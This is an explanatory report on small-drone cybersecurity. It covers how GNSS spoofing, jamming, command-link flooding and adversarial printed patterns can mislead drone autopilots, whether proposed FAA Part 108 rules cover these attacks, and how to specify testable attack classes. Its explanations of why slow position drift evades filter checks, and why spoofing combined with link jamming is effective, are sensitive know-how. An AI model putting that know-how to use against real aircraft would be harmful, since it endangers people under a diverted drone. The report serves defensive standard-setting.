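# Which attacks small drones must withstand: specifying the classes and tracking what is feasible

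## How a small drone flies itself, and who regulates it

A small drone is an unmanned aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds, the limit that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sets in Part 107 of its rules. Companies and public agencies use small drones to deliver parcels, survey land, inspect power lines and reach emergencies before a patrol car does. Many of these flights go beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the drone depends on its autonomy, the onboard functions that sense, estimate position, plan and act without a person commanding each step. Someone who feeds those functions false information can divert or crash the drone without touching it. Regulators, buyers and manufacturers therefore need a list of the attacks a drone must withstand, and knowing how drones fly helps them write it.

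Suppose a delivery drone is following a preset route over houses, two miles from its depot, and its operator sees it only as a symbol on a map. Somebody near the route transmits counterfeit GNSS (satellite navigation system, such as GPS) signals, and the drone's receiver starts to report a position that slowly shifts east of the true one. The autopilot corrects the apparent error by flying west. The symbol stays on the planned route because the map shows the same position estimate that the autopilot steers by. Meanwhile, the drone is drifting toward a radio mast that the planned route cleared by a comfortable margin.

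### From sensors to motors

The autopilot relies on sensors to fly the drone. An inertial measurement unit measures rotation and acceleration, a GNSS receiver gives position and velocity, a magnetometer gives heading, and a barometer gives height. Many drones also have cameras and a range finder. The inertial unit responds fast, but its small errors accumulate when the autopilot sums its readings into a position. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, a position computed this way is useful for a few seconds.

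State estimation is the step that combines these readings. PX4, another open-source autopilot, runs an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the drone's orientation, velocity and position, along with the wind and the biases of its own sensors. The motion sensors supply a prediction of where the drone should be now, and the other sensors correct it. Engineers call the gap between a measurement and its prediction the innovation. In one dimension the correction is

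new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and R that of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is good to 2 metres and the satellite fix to 1 metre. Then K is 4/5, and a fix 1 metre east of the prediction pulls the estimate 0.8 metres east. The next prediction starts from that shifted estimate.

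This is why an attacker does better to shift the reported position gradually than to make it jump. Before PX4 uses satellite data, it requires by default at least six satellites and a horizontal error below 3 metres, among other checks, for ten seconds. It continues to validate measurements in flight. A fix that jumps half a kilometre will fail validation, but one that drifts slowly produces only a small innovation each time. The quality figures offer little help because they come from the GNSS data themselves, and a strong counterfeit signal can look like excellent reception.

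The next step is perception, in which software, increasingly using learned models, identifies obstacles, people and places to land from camera images and range readings. A planner then picks a path. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, a 2024 paper by Sheh, Geappen and Harriss for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a range of planners. Simple ones fly a straight line, better ones go around unexpected obstacles, and the most capable compare many routes by power use and risk or determine autonomously how to find and follow an object. Motor control turns the chosen path into tilt and rotor speed many times a second, and the resulting motion feeds back into the sensors.

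Because the drone's control system is a loop, a false input usually affects more than the estimate it enters. PX4 uses satellite height as the drift-free reference when it estimates the barometer's bias, so a false satellite height can corrupt the correction applied to a working barometer. PX4's backup heading estimate also uses satellite velocity. If the position estimate is wrong, an obstacle that the camera has located correctly relative to the drone ends up in the wrong place on any map built from that estimate. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* warns that bad data from the motion sensors can produce large innovations (differences between measured and predicted values) for all measurements, because those sensors supply the prediction. In the log, healthy sensors would then appear to fail together.

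### When the preset responses help and when they do not

Autopilots have preset responses to trouble, known as failsafes. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists them in order of increasing severity: a warning, hovering in place, returning home, landing, stopping the motors, and terminating the flight, which may release a parachute. The failsafe for loss of position is triggered when no sensor that constrains the drone's speed or position has supplied usable data for a set time or, on hovering aircraft, when the filter's estimate of its position error grows too large. A multirotor on an autonomous flight then tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it cannot return, it lands, and if it has no position estimate at all, it simply descends.

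Jamming drowns a wanted signal in interference so that the receiver cannot pick it up. On a drone with no other source of position, it sets off this sequence more or less as the engineers intended, but the drone comes down on whatever is underneath, which may be what the attacker wants. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, as in the delivery case. It may set off neither trigger, because data keep arriving and the computed error stays small.

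Worse, several other safeguards depend on the falsified position. The geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, checks the drone's position using either the filter's estimate or the GNSS device's direct output, and here both are wrong. PX4 can also send a drone home when the battery holds only enough for the trip back, but it computes the length of that trip from the falsified position. If the radio link drops and the autopilot follows an instruction to return home, the drone will fly to a place offset from home by the error the attacker introduced.

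Most PX4 failsafes first make the drone hold still, to give the user time to notice and override. This helps only if the user is watching and can see that something is wrong.

### What the pilot can see

Sheh and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system follows predefined instructions and can deviate from them only in simple ways, such as a robot stopping at an obstacle. An autonomous system makes decisions using its own sensing and computation. By this definition, ordinary drones have some autonomy even when a pilot is flying them. Their best example is wind compensation: a modern drone uses GPS and cameras to counteract the wind, so the pilot can fly as if the air were still. A drone flying slowly forward into a strong headwind may be near its mechanical limits relative to the air, but the pilot sees only a drone moving slowly. If the drone can no longer compensate,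 the pilot has had no warning and has little time to react.

The FAA uses "autonomous" differently. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts individual tasks into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot do a task. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it. Alternative automation needs no monitoring, but the pilot can still do the task by hand. A task is "autonomous" only if the pilot has no means of performing it. Because the categories apply to tasks, the agency discourages talk of "autonomous aircraft" and asks which task is meant.

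Someone writing security requirements needs the definition from Sheh and colleagues to find where a false input can drive a decision, and the FAA's to determine whether a person is still in a position to catch that input. Such people are becoming scarcer on BVLOS flights. In its framework, the FAA anticipates operations in which a group of people manages a larger group of aircraft. Its proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight, Part 108, was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Under that proposal, flight coordinators without pilot certificates would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. According to the proposal's preamble, as quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease".

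According to a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), operators objected that coordinators would give only high-level commands through automated systems, removing human intervention as a safety backstop. This objection is strong for problems that a pilot can recognise, such as a drone wobbling or losing height, but much weaker for the delivery drone, because a certificated pilot two miles away would be reading the same false map. Manual control helps only after somebody has realised that the map is wrong, perhaps by comparing it with the live video.

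Crewed aircraft can fall back on conventional navigation aids when satellite navigation fails. According to NIST's *PSCR UAS Working Group Reading List*, virtually all public safety drones depend on satellite navigation and cannot switch to those aids.

### Why an attack is not just another fault

Most of aviation's traditional protections against faults rely on those faults occurring at random. If each of two receivers failed independently on one flight in ten thousand, both would fail on the same flight about once in a hundred million flights. This calculation does not hold for an attack, because one transmitter can reach both antennas. Recent versions of PX4 can compare two receivers and by default report when their horizontal positions differ by more than 5 metres. This is a good test for a broken receiver, but it may miss a counterfeit signal that both receivers follow, because their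 positions may still agree closely.

A sensible response to a fault can be the wrong response to an attack. PX4's default setting is designed for conditions where GNSS is generally reliable and will probably recover. If the filter has rejected satellite positions for long enough and has no other source of position, it resets its estimate to the satellite position. An operator would want this after a brief glitch, but under spoofing it lets the attacker control the estimate. PX4 offers another setting for places where GNSS might be unavailable indefinitely. This setting avoids such resets while other position or velocity data remain, but if the drone's estimate has drifted too far by the time a genuine signal returns, the filter labels that signal faulty. Neither setting detects a false signal that is already present when the drone starts up, because the filter has nothing to compare it with.

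An attacker looks for the worst case and can pick the moment, the place and the input. This matters most for learned models, which can be made to err by adversarial examples, inputs such as printed patterns designed for that purpose. Sheh and colleagues cite road signs that a vision system misread after someone applied a few small stickers, though no human driver would have thought the stickers changed the signs' meaning. Random dirt might almost never produce that error, so the system would pass a test that used random dirt. Every drone in a fleet that runs the same model is prone to the same error, and Sheh and colleagues do not regard grounding the whole fleet as a workable remedy.

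A navigation system can be misled even when nothing malfunctions. Sheh and colleagues recount how, in 2020, an artist pulled 99 phones across a bridge in a wagon and Google Maps reported a traffic jam. The phones really were moving slowly across the bridge, so there was no fault to find, but a delivery service that planned its routes with that traffic data would still have avoided the bridge.

### Who writes the rules

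Three kinds of institution help regulate small drones in the United States, but only the FAA can make rules that bind drone operators. Its newer rules tend to specify the required result and leave the method open. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, describes the Part 108 proposal as performance-based regulation in this sense.

A general requirement needs a more specific standard or method for showing that a drone meets it. The FAA calls one that it accepts a "means of compliance". For example, under the existing rule on flights over people, anyone who designs a small drone for category 2 or 3 must follow an accepted means of compliance (FAA, 2025). A private company can write the method. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA outlines acceptable means of compliance for small drones flying over people* reports that in October 2025 the agency accepted one written by Aerial Vehicle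 Safety Solutions, calling it "an acceptable means, but not the only means".

More often the detail comes from a standards body, a private organisation whose committees agree on technical documents. ASTM, one of the main standards bodies for drones, has been drafting design practices for increasingly autonomous flight. Such a standard gains legal force only when the FAA accepts it. Under the Part 108 proposal, which would also cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, a drone's airworthiness would depend on meeting such standards.

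NIST has no authority over aircraft, but it publishes voluntary frameworks, attack taxonomies and test methods. Its Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework set out how an organisation should identify and manage risk. NIST describes them in its reading list as "50,000 foot, application-agnostic" views, and Sheh and colleagues say that neither is a checklist. They add that most guidance on AI risk deals with privacy, fairness and generated content, and that agencies need to write more guidance for uncrewed vehicles. A manufacturer could follow both frameworks and still not know whether its drone must withstand a particular attack, such as one that shifts its satellite position sideways at half a metre per second.

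The FAA's automation framework does not settle that either. Its one sentence on security requires automated systems to be resilient to "existing and novel security threats" but names none. Even so, *Drone Normalization* (2026), the FAA's strategy to 2030, proposes using the framework to enable more complex drone operations. Someone on a standards committee, inside the agency or at a company drafting its own means of compliance will have to specify which threats are meant.

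That person has two tasks. The first is to write the list, describing each attack closely enough that a laboratory can reproduce it and a manufacturer can tell when the drone has passed. "Resists spoofing" is too vague because it doesn't specify how strong the false signal is, how fast it drifts or what the drone should do in response. The second task is to keep the list up to date as attacks and drones change. According to NIST's reading list, interference with satellite navigation spread as the price of the equipment plummeted, so hobbyists may be able to afford an attack that a committee dismissed as too expensive while the drones it approved are still in use. A software update can also alter a drone's failsafe or replace a learned model.

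## What current and proposed rules require, and which attacks they leave out

The FAA has so far imposed no cybersecurity rules on BVLOS drone flights, so the rules now in force offer little basis for a list of attacks. Part 108 and its companion Part 146, which covers the data services that drones rely on, would impose the first such rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a law firm's guide to the security provisions.

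Neither part is law yet, and any of the proposed duties may still change. The FAA wrote the proposal with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees civil aviation security. They published it in August 2025 and received more than a million comments (FAA and TSA, 2025). Congress had given the FAA 16 months from publication to issue a final rule, but the FAA missed that deadline, 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported the next day that the text was still with the White House office that reviews major rules, where it had been since 10 July.

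In September 2026, the TSA was planning closed sessions in which industry representatives would help shape model security programs for BVLOS flights, according to *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions* (Ryan, 2026). Drone makers who don't attend may never learn which attacks were discussed.

### What each party would have to do

Proposed section 108.875 applies most directly to the aircraft. It would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions" (IUEI), aviation's term for cyber attacks on an aircraft. The FAA did not prescribe a cybersecurity standard for them to follow.

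That omission matters because of how these drones would be approved. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, they would not need traditional airworthiness certificates, and manufacturers would test them against industry standards. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* explains that, under section 108.715, the manufacturer would then declare that its design meets the standards, including those on cybersecurity. If the accepted standard does not include a test with a false satellite signal, a manufacturer could truthfully declare compliance for a drone that would follow such a signal into a radio mast.

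The FAA's proposed rules would require drone operators to write a cybersecurity policy. The requirement would apply to holders of the proposed permits, which cover lower-risk work such as package delivery, and of the proposed certificates, which cover larger or riskier operations (sections 108.435 and 108.535). The policy would have to describe, at a minimum, how the operator protects its software, hardware and networks from unauthorized access, limits employees' network privileges to what their jobs require, and prepares for and responds to cyber attacks. The operator would have to review it at least once a year.

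These duties are sensible for an office network, but an operator could perform all of them perfectly without making its drones any harder to spoof. The FAA's reasoning may explain the emphasis. MeriTalk's *FAA Proposes Tougher Cyber Rules for Drones in New Flight Plan* quotes the agency calling drones "susceptible to many of the same cybersecurity risks as other connected technologies". Drones do share those risks, but unlike an office server, they also steer by what their sensors measure.

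Section 146.305 would put similar duties on automated data service providers, the companies that plan flights, track drones and keep them apart at low altitude. For them, the FAA does name an international standard for managing information security, ISO 27001, which it calls "one way, but not the only way, to demonstrate compliance".

Pipeline and chemical industry groups supported mandatory safeguards for traffic management providers. They wrote in a filing that the providers "handle sensitive operational data, including flight paths near critical infrastructure" (quoted in Beard (2025), *Pipeline sector urges FAA to set cyber safeguards for traffic management systems*). Their concern is who can read the data, but false data are the greater danger to a drone in flight. The FAA seems to know this. *Beyond Line of Sight*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies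 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the agency as writing that BVLOS flight is "predicated on the fidelity and assurance of the data". Blocking unauthorized access only partly protects that fidelity, because false data can enter a system without a break-in, as they did when the artist with the wagon of phones misled Google Maps.

### What the FAA would hear about

Operators would also have to report any cybersecurity incident that results in loss of control of the drone or in unauthorized access to their facilities, aircraft, cargo, networks or data. The report would describe the incident, the vulnerabilities behind it and the corrective action. Crowell & Moring place this duty in section 108.45 and note that the deadline, "96 hours after the occurrence", runs from the event, not its discovery.

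The difference is large for a spoofed drone. Suppose a false GNSS signal pulls a drone off course and it lands hard in a field, apparently because of a gust. If an engineer finds the false positions in the log a week later, the report is already three days late.

*U.S. Chamber calls on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements* (Beard, 2025) describes a filing in which the US Chamber of Commerce called the cyber reporting requirement "overly broad" and asked the FAA to limit it to incidents that affect the safety of drone operations. That limit would reasonably exclude stolen payroll records. But it would also exclude cases where someone has copied a drone's control software and not yet affected any flight, and the FAA would surely want to know about those.

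The reporting duty is in one respect too narrow to keep a list of attacks current. If a drone detects a false signal and flies home safely, its operator would not have to report the attack, because there was no loss of control or unauthorized access. The FAA would therefore learn about some successful attacks but very little about how often people attempt them.

Data service providers would have to report unscheduled outages and unauthorized access, but the FAA has not specified what their notices should contain. Manufacturers would have ten calendar days to report an "identified hazard" in an FAA-accepted model. The proposal does not define "hazard". Crowell & Moring thinks the FAA could reasonably count cybersecurity incidents as hazards, but a manufacturer could argue otherwise.

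### Five attacks and one definition

What section 108.875 requires depends on what counts as an IUEI. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA's proposed rule for airliners and other large aeroplanes, discusses a definition from the glossary of RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics. An IUEI is an event, caused by human action, that could affect the aircraft through unauthorized "access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or of aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. The FAA adopted it for the 2024 proposal, but Crowell & Moring describe the same inclusions and exclusions for Part 108.

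| Attack | What bears on it in the definition | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the drone's software | An express inclusion | Yes |
| Hijacked command link | Unauthorized use of an aircraft system interface | Yes |
| GNSS spoofing | An effect of an external system, but perhaps a "physical attack" | Arguable, probably yes |
| GNSS jamming | An express exclusion | No |
| Printed pattern that fools a camera | Human action, but no obvious unauthorized access | Arguable, probably no |

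The definition covers flooding a command link with well-formed messages until the drone stops responding, because this denies the use of an interface, but it does not cover jamming the same link with noise. The manufacturer would therefore have to protect against only the flood of messages, even though the operator loses the drone either way.

The case for counting GNSS spoofing is good. The counterfeit transmitter is an external system, and a person is using it to change what the aircraft does. In the same 2024 proposal, the FAA lists "GPS and satellite-based augmentation system digital data" among the sources of cybersecurity vulnerability in modern designs, next to maintenance laptops and USB devices. (Augmentation systems broadcast corrections to GPS.)

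A manufacturer could still argue that section 108.875 does not require it to test for spoofing. Civil GPS is an open broadcast, and an ordinary receiver accepts any signal on the right frequency in the right format, so it is hard to say whose authorization the attacker lacked, except perhaps the radio regulator's. The manufacturer could also cite the words "digital data". A receiver calculates its position from the times at which signals arrive, and uses the data they carry to locate the satellites. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine data with altered timing can therefore change the calculated position without falsifying any of the data. The list also comes from the FAA's explanation of a rule for airliners and does not bind anyone applying section 108.875.

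The FAA's wording also leaves the scope of the exclusion unclear. A footnote refers to "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", but the discussion of the rule refers to "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming". If jamming is an example of a physical attack, a reader could also exclude other attacks that reach the drone as radio waves, light or sound, which might include spoofing. If the two are separate, "physical attacks" can have its ordinary meaning, such as cutting wires or contaminating fuel, which the FAA leaves to other agencies, and jamming is the only non-physical attack excluded.

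Crowell & Moring's guide also has "or", which seems the better reading because few people would call a signal from a transmitter two miles away a physical attack. With "or", the definition covers spoofing. But whether a drone needs protection from spoofing shouldn't depend on whether the text says "such as" or "or".

A printed pattern fits the definition less well. Suppose someone lays a printed sheet on a pond cover, and a delivery drone's learned model mistakes it for a clear place to land. The person intended the error but didn't gain access to anything, and the sheet isn't electronic. To count this as an IUEI, one would have to call the camera an aircraft system interface and the sheet an unauthorized use of it. Suppose instead that the attacker caused the same landing by tampering with the model before the manufacturer installed it. Crowell & Moring count software supply-chain attacks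 as IUEI, so the manufacturer would have to protect against that.

Machine learning standards may not close this gap. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are working jointly on AI in aircraft through their committees G-34 and WG-114. Anyone who wants to rely on that work for Part 108 should check whether the required safety analysis assumes an opponent who picks the worst input, or only weather and lighting that happen to be bad.

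Jamming is excluded, which leaves drones more exposed than airliners, because airliners can fall back on conventional navigation aids. The FAA could still treat jamming as a safety matter by requiring drones to respond safely to lost reception, whatever the cause. How much this protected people would depend largely on how the laboratory ran the test. If it switched off the signal over an empty field, landing immediately would be a safe response, but an attacker could wait until the drone was over a playground, where landing immediately could injure someone.

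### Would a standard like NIST's cover deceived sensors?

In a sentence that Crowell & Moring quote, the FAA indicates that manufacturers could comply by following a standard whose requirements resemble those of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The agency also invited comments on which standards would be appropriate.

The current version of that framework groups its outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the framework's guidance on roles and responsibilities to examine how the FAA and TSA divide aviation cybersecurity, and the guidance suits that purpose well.

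Under the outcomes that come closest to covering a deceived sensor, an organisation should protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data it stores, transmits and processes. Counterfeit satellite signals and printed patterns deceive the sensor before these protections apply. The receiver measures the false signal accurately, so every later copy of the measurement can be wrong even if it is intact and encrypted.

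A diligent manufacturer could still use the framework to identify spoofing as a threat, since organisations that follow it identify the threats to their assets, and GNSS spoofing is an obvious threat to a drone. NIST has also published a separate profile that applies the framework to positioning, navigation and timing services and covers both disruption and manipulation of them. But the FAA mentions only the framework in the sentence Crowell & Moring quote. A less diligent manufacturer could apply all six headings to its servers, software updates and staff passwords without ever testing a drone with a GNSS simulator.

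### How airliners managed with general wording

The FAA has used wording this general before. Since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787, it has dealt with airliner cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules for a particular design that the ordinary regulations do not adequately cover. These have generally required manufacturers to protect the aeroplane against unauthorized access, prevent malicious changes to the systems it needs for safe flight, and set up procedures to maintain that protection in service, without specifying any particular attack.

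Turning this practice into a standing rule has been slow. A working group of government and industry experts recommended a rule in 2016, Congress told the FAA to consider it in 2018, and the agency published its proposal in August 2024. By 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House for approval. That day it issued another special condition, for a Honeywell project on the Boeing 757-200, according to *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulation.

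General wording has worked for airliners because other documents supply the technical details. Chemical Facility Security News explains that the FAA typically gives these details to the manufacturer and FAA inspectors in a means-of-compliance document. In the early projects, the FAA set out its position in an issue paper, the manufacturer wrote a certification plan to match, and the FAA approved the plan. Later, manufacturers asked to use guidance published by RTCA.

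Under the 2024 proposal, the manufacturer would write the list of attacks. It would identify every threat condition connected with its systems and interfaces, assess how severe the effects would be and how likely someone is to exploit a weakness, and mitigate the risk where safety requires it. The FAA would judge whether the manufacturer had done enough, and could send the list back.

This arrangement depends on there being few manufacturers and few applications. Five US companies make large aeroplanes of this kind. The FAA processed 68 cybersecurity special conditions from 2013 to 2022, and it estimates that each took about 170 hours of staff time on average, or some 11,500 hours in total. Part 108 is meant for a much larger and faster-moving market, and the manufacturer's own declaration would replace much of the exchange between manufacturer and FAA. The accepted standard would have to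 provide for drones what issue papers and engineers' judgement provide for airliners.

Europe moved faster, with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) finalising cybersecurity provisions for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers in July 2020. The provisions also cover small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient. For large aeroplanes, EASA directly adopted the 2016 working group's wording. That wording also relies on the term IUEI, so it leaves the same room for argument about whether spoofing is covered. EU product rules for small drones are more specific about one entry point. For some classes, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires a data link protected against unauthorised access to the command and control functions, but this requirement does not cover attacks that deceive a sensor.

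### Leaving the method open without leaving out the result

CSIS argues that collision-avoidance requirements should be "performance based and technology neutral", so that operators can use onboard sensors, ground-based infrastructure or something not yet invented. The argument also holds for protection against attacks. Protection against spoofing might come from an antenna that senses a signal's direction, a camera that tracks the ground, or a better comparison with the inertial unit. A rule that required one of these methods would still bind manufacturers to it after attackers had learned to defeat it.

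The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that government contractors have already struggled with similar requirements, and that the requirement's flexibility "leaves risky room for interpretation". A technician who has to check that a drone is "protected from IUEI" does not know which transmitter to use, how strong to make the signal or what would count as a failure, so two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same drone without either making a mistake.

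This is an objection to leaving out the result, though, and a rule can specify a result while leaving the method open. Suppose a rule required a drone to stay within 30 metres of its true route, or land in a safe area, while a false satellite position drifts sideways at half a metre per second for ten minutes. A drone that followed the false signal would end up 300 metres off course and fail. The manufacturer could use any antenna, camera or filter to pass. One laboratory could run the test and another could repeat it. Section 108.875 also leaves the method open, but it has no equivalent of the 30-metre limit.

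Numerical limits have drawbacks. From a published limit of half a metre per second, an attacker can infer that the drone may never have been tested against a drift of one metre per second, and some manufacturers will design only to pass the test. A limit that seemed generous when it was chosen can also become too weak as equipment gets cheaper. These drawbacks justify testing beyond the limit and revising it often, but they are poor reasons for having no limit, because an attacker can buy the same drone and find out what it does at one metre per second, while a public agency choosing between two models has only the manufacturer's declaration.

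The broad duty in section 108.875 is still worth keeping because the FAA can invoke it when an unlisted attack appears. The standard under it should name GNSS spoofing, GNSS jamming and deceptive patterns, and set a limit on the attacker's capabilities and a passing result for each. Manufacturers then could not leave out any of these attacks by arguing about what "electronic" or "physical" means.

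## How to define an attack class so that it can be required and tested

An attack class is a set of attacks that share an entry point, a mechanism and a stated limit on the attacker, so that one requirement and one test can cover them. The name "GNSS spoofing" is not enough to define a class, because the attacker could be a hobbyist with a cheap transmitter or a specialist who has taken the same model of drone apart. A standard therefore needs an entry for each class, with the same few fields in each.

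### The fields of an entry

*Overview of Security of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Vanderveen, 2023) defines a threat as an asset, an agent that can harm it, and the harmful action. That is enough to explain the concern, but a laboratory also needs test conditions and a criterion for passing.

The entry point is where the false input reaches the drone, such as the GNSS antenna, the camera or the command link. The mechanism is how that input causes an error. Two attacks can have the same effect through different mechanisms. ASSURE's *Illustrate the Need for UAS Cybersecurity Oversight & Risk Management* (2025), a university consortium's catalogue of attacks for the FAA (project A58), compares jamming a link with flooding it. A jammer has to be near the drone, while flooding overloads the network with useless packets and can be done from far away. Testing a drone with a jammer therefore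 reveals very little about how it withstands flooding.

The attacker's aim determines which errors count. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, from untargeted ones, where any wrong answer will do. A drone looking for a place to land may end up in a pond if it mistakes a pond cover for a lawn, while the reverse mistake usually just loses it one possible landing place. A test that counted both errors equally would reward a manufacturer for removing the harmless one.

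The attacker budget limits the attacker's access, knowledge, equipment, time and signal strength. The limit on knowledge is probably the hardest to set. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about a model, including its defences, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. They call black-box attacks the most practical, so a manufacturer could reasonably ask for a black-box budget.

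Keeping the design secret is weak protection for a drone that will be in use for years. An attacker can buy the drone and experiment on it, or train a substitute model, find patterns that fool it and try them on the real drone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A drone that reveals only where it lands would take longer to study, because those methods query a classifier directly. It is still safer to assume that the attacker knows the design and its defences, and to limit the equipment, time and access that the attack class allows.

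A budget is an upper limit, so it includes crude attacks as well as clever ones. The NIST taxonomy describes a case in which people evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any mathematical optimisation. A laboratory that tested a drone only with computed patterns could miss that a plain blue tarpaulin also fools it.

The last condition is the flight phase. A position error of 10 metres is usually harmless when a drone is high above a field, but during landing it can put the drone on a road. The A58 framework has a field for the flight phase, but the entries are rarely specific. One of its two entries on GPS spoofing lists every phase flown beyond visual line of sight, and the other lists takeoff, mission execution and landing. Neither singles out start-up, when a false position is especially hard to detect.

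### Which outcome is enough

An entry must also state whether a drone under attack has to finish its mission, continue in a degraded mode, or end the flight safely.

Finishing the mission is necessary when stopping would be dangerous, as it might be for a drone carrying a defibrillator. It may also be necessary when an attack is so cheap that one person could ground every delivery in a district. Finishing the mission is the most expensive outcome to require, because the drone needs a good substitute for whatever the attacker takes away.

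In a degraded mode, the drone gives up something, such as speed, its delivery or a sensor flagged as unreliable, and flies to a place where it can land. This mode is sufficient if the remaining sensors can guide the drone there. The entry should specify how long the mode must last and what the drone must still be able to do. Otherwise, a drone that hovers until its battery runs out could pass.

Ending the flight safely is enough when a safe landing place is within reach throughout the phase and landing does not lead to something worse. It is not enough if the attacker wants the cargo, because landing would let the attacker take it.

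For jamming that a drone cannot resist, ASSURE recommends a safety mode such as hovering, landing or manual control, but does not specify when each is sufficient. Its discussion of fuzzing (bombarding software with random inputs) explains why this is difficult. A pass or a fail is hard to define because correct behaviour depends on the surroundings. For example, a drone might move forward normally, land when it loses GPS and reverse near an obstacle. This is a good objection to a test that uses every kind of input, but a much weaker one once an entry specifies the attack and the flight phase, because the entry's author can then work out the correct behaviour in advance.

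The entry should also limit false alarms. Otherwise, a drone that landed whenever its reception briefly weakened would pass any test that accepts a safe landing, even though people would object to it flying over their homes.

*How Cyber-Resilient Are Unmanned Aircraft Systems?* (Montaruli, Patriarca and Taurino, 2026) reviewed 28 surveys and found that most of the work concerned identifying, preventing and detecting attacks, with little on recovery. For a spoofed drone, recovery largely means deciding when to trust satellite signals again. PX4's settings show that a drone can err by accepting a false signal too readily or by rejecting a genuine one. The test should therefore continue after the attack stops.

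### The requirement as a formula

Let B be the attacker budget and A(B) the set of all attacks in the class that stay within it. Let H be a named hazard, such as landing outside a safe area, and p the highest acceptable probability of that hazard. The requirement is

for every attack a in A(B): P(H | a) ≤ p

where P(H | a) is the probability of the hazard if somebody carries out attack a during the stated flight phase. This probability reflects things that nobody chooses, such as gusts, sensor noise and the positions of the satellites. The attacker does choose the attack, so the formula does not average over attacks.

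Suppose a laboratory prints 1,000 patterns. Of these, 999 never fool the drone, and one makes it land on the pond cover nine times out of ten. The average probability of the hazard is 0.0009, well below a limit of 1 in 100. But an attacker who finds the pattern that works will use it, and the probability of the hazard is then 0.9. The drone fails the requirement, though it would have passed a test based on the average.

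The formula also leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. That likelihood helps a committee score the class and decide whether to require protection against it. If the formula included it, a drone that crashes under every attack could pass because attacks are rare.

A manufacturer may object that nobody can meet a requirement that must hold "for every attack". Vassilev and colleagues give this objection some support, reporting theoretical results which imply that fully robust AI systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions. The budget supplies some of those assumptions, and p allows for occasional failure.

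Proving that a drone meets the condition is harder. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times and takes the model's most frequent answer. For some images, this guarantees that the answer will not change if the total alteration to the pixels stays below a certain size. But a printed sheet can replace the part of the image it covers, so a guarantee about small alterations may not apply. The best available evidence may be that capable people searched hard for a pattern within the budget and did not find one that worked.

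Attackers can also combine classes. ASSURE warns that network attacks are particularly dangerous when combined with others, because losing the link typically forces a drone into an autonomous error mode. An attacker could cut the link and then use false GPS signals to reroute the drone. A drone might pass separate tests for a lost link and for spoofing but still fail when both happen together.

There are too many possible combinations of attacks to test them all, but the spoofing class should include spoofing combined with jamming of the drone's link. ASSURE considers jamming easier than spoofing and notes that the same mechanism can generally do both, so an attacker equipped to spoof a drone can probably jam its link as well.

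### What three existing lists provide

The A58 framework contains 20 types of attack: seven on networks, eight on software and five on hardware. They range from replayed messages and stolen passwords to attacks that drain the battery. Most entries explain how the attack works, how to defend against it and what happens if it succeeds. This suits the framework's purpose of helping engineers look up threats and find mitigations and tools. Legal rulings forced the project to alter its planned tests.

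The entries do not set an attacker budget or a passing result, and their remarks on difficulty cannot replace either. According to the entry on hardware spoofing, spoofing GPS or other sensors can be difficult because it takes specialised signal generators, yet the same entry later describes spoofing attacks as cheap to carry out. Both may be true of different attackers, but a laboratory has to know which attacker to imitate.

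None of the 20 headings concerns attacks on learned perception. The closest entry, on hardware spoofing, covers false readings from any sensor, including radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). But when a drone mistakes a printed sheet for a clear place to land, its camera has recorded the sheet accurately, and the error arises in the model. The entry also recommends computer vision as one of several ways to check a drone's position if GPS fails, so a manufacturer using the framework as a checklist could add a camera to protect against spoofing without considering what could fool the software that interprets its images.

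NIST's taxonomy fills that gap by classifying attacks according to the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Using the printed sheet is an evasion attack because it happens after deployment, violates the model's integrity and requires the attacker to control what the model sees. Tampering with the training images would be a poisoning attack, which needs a different test.

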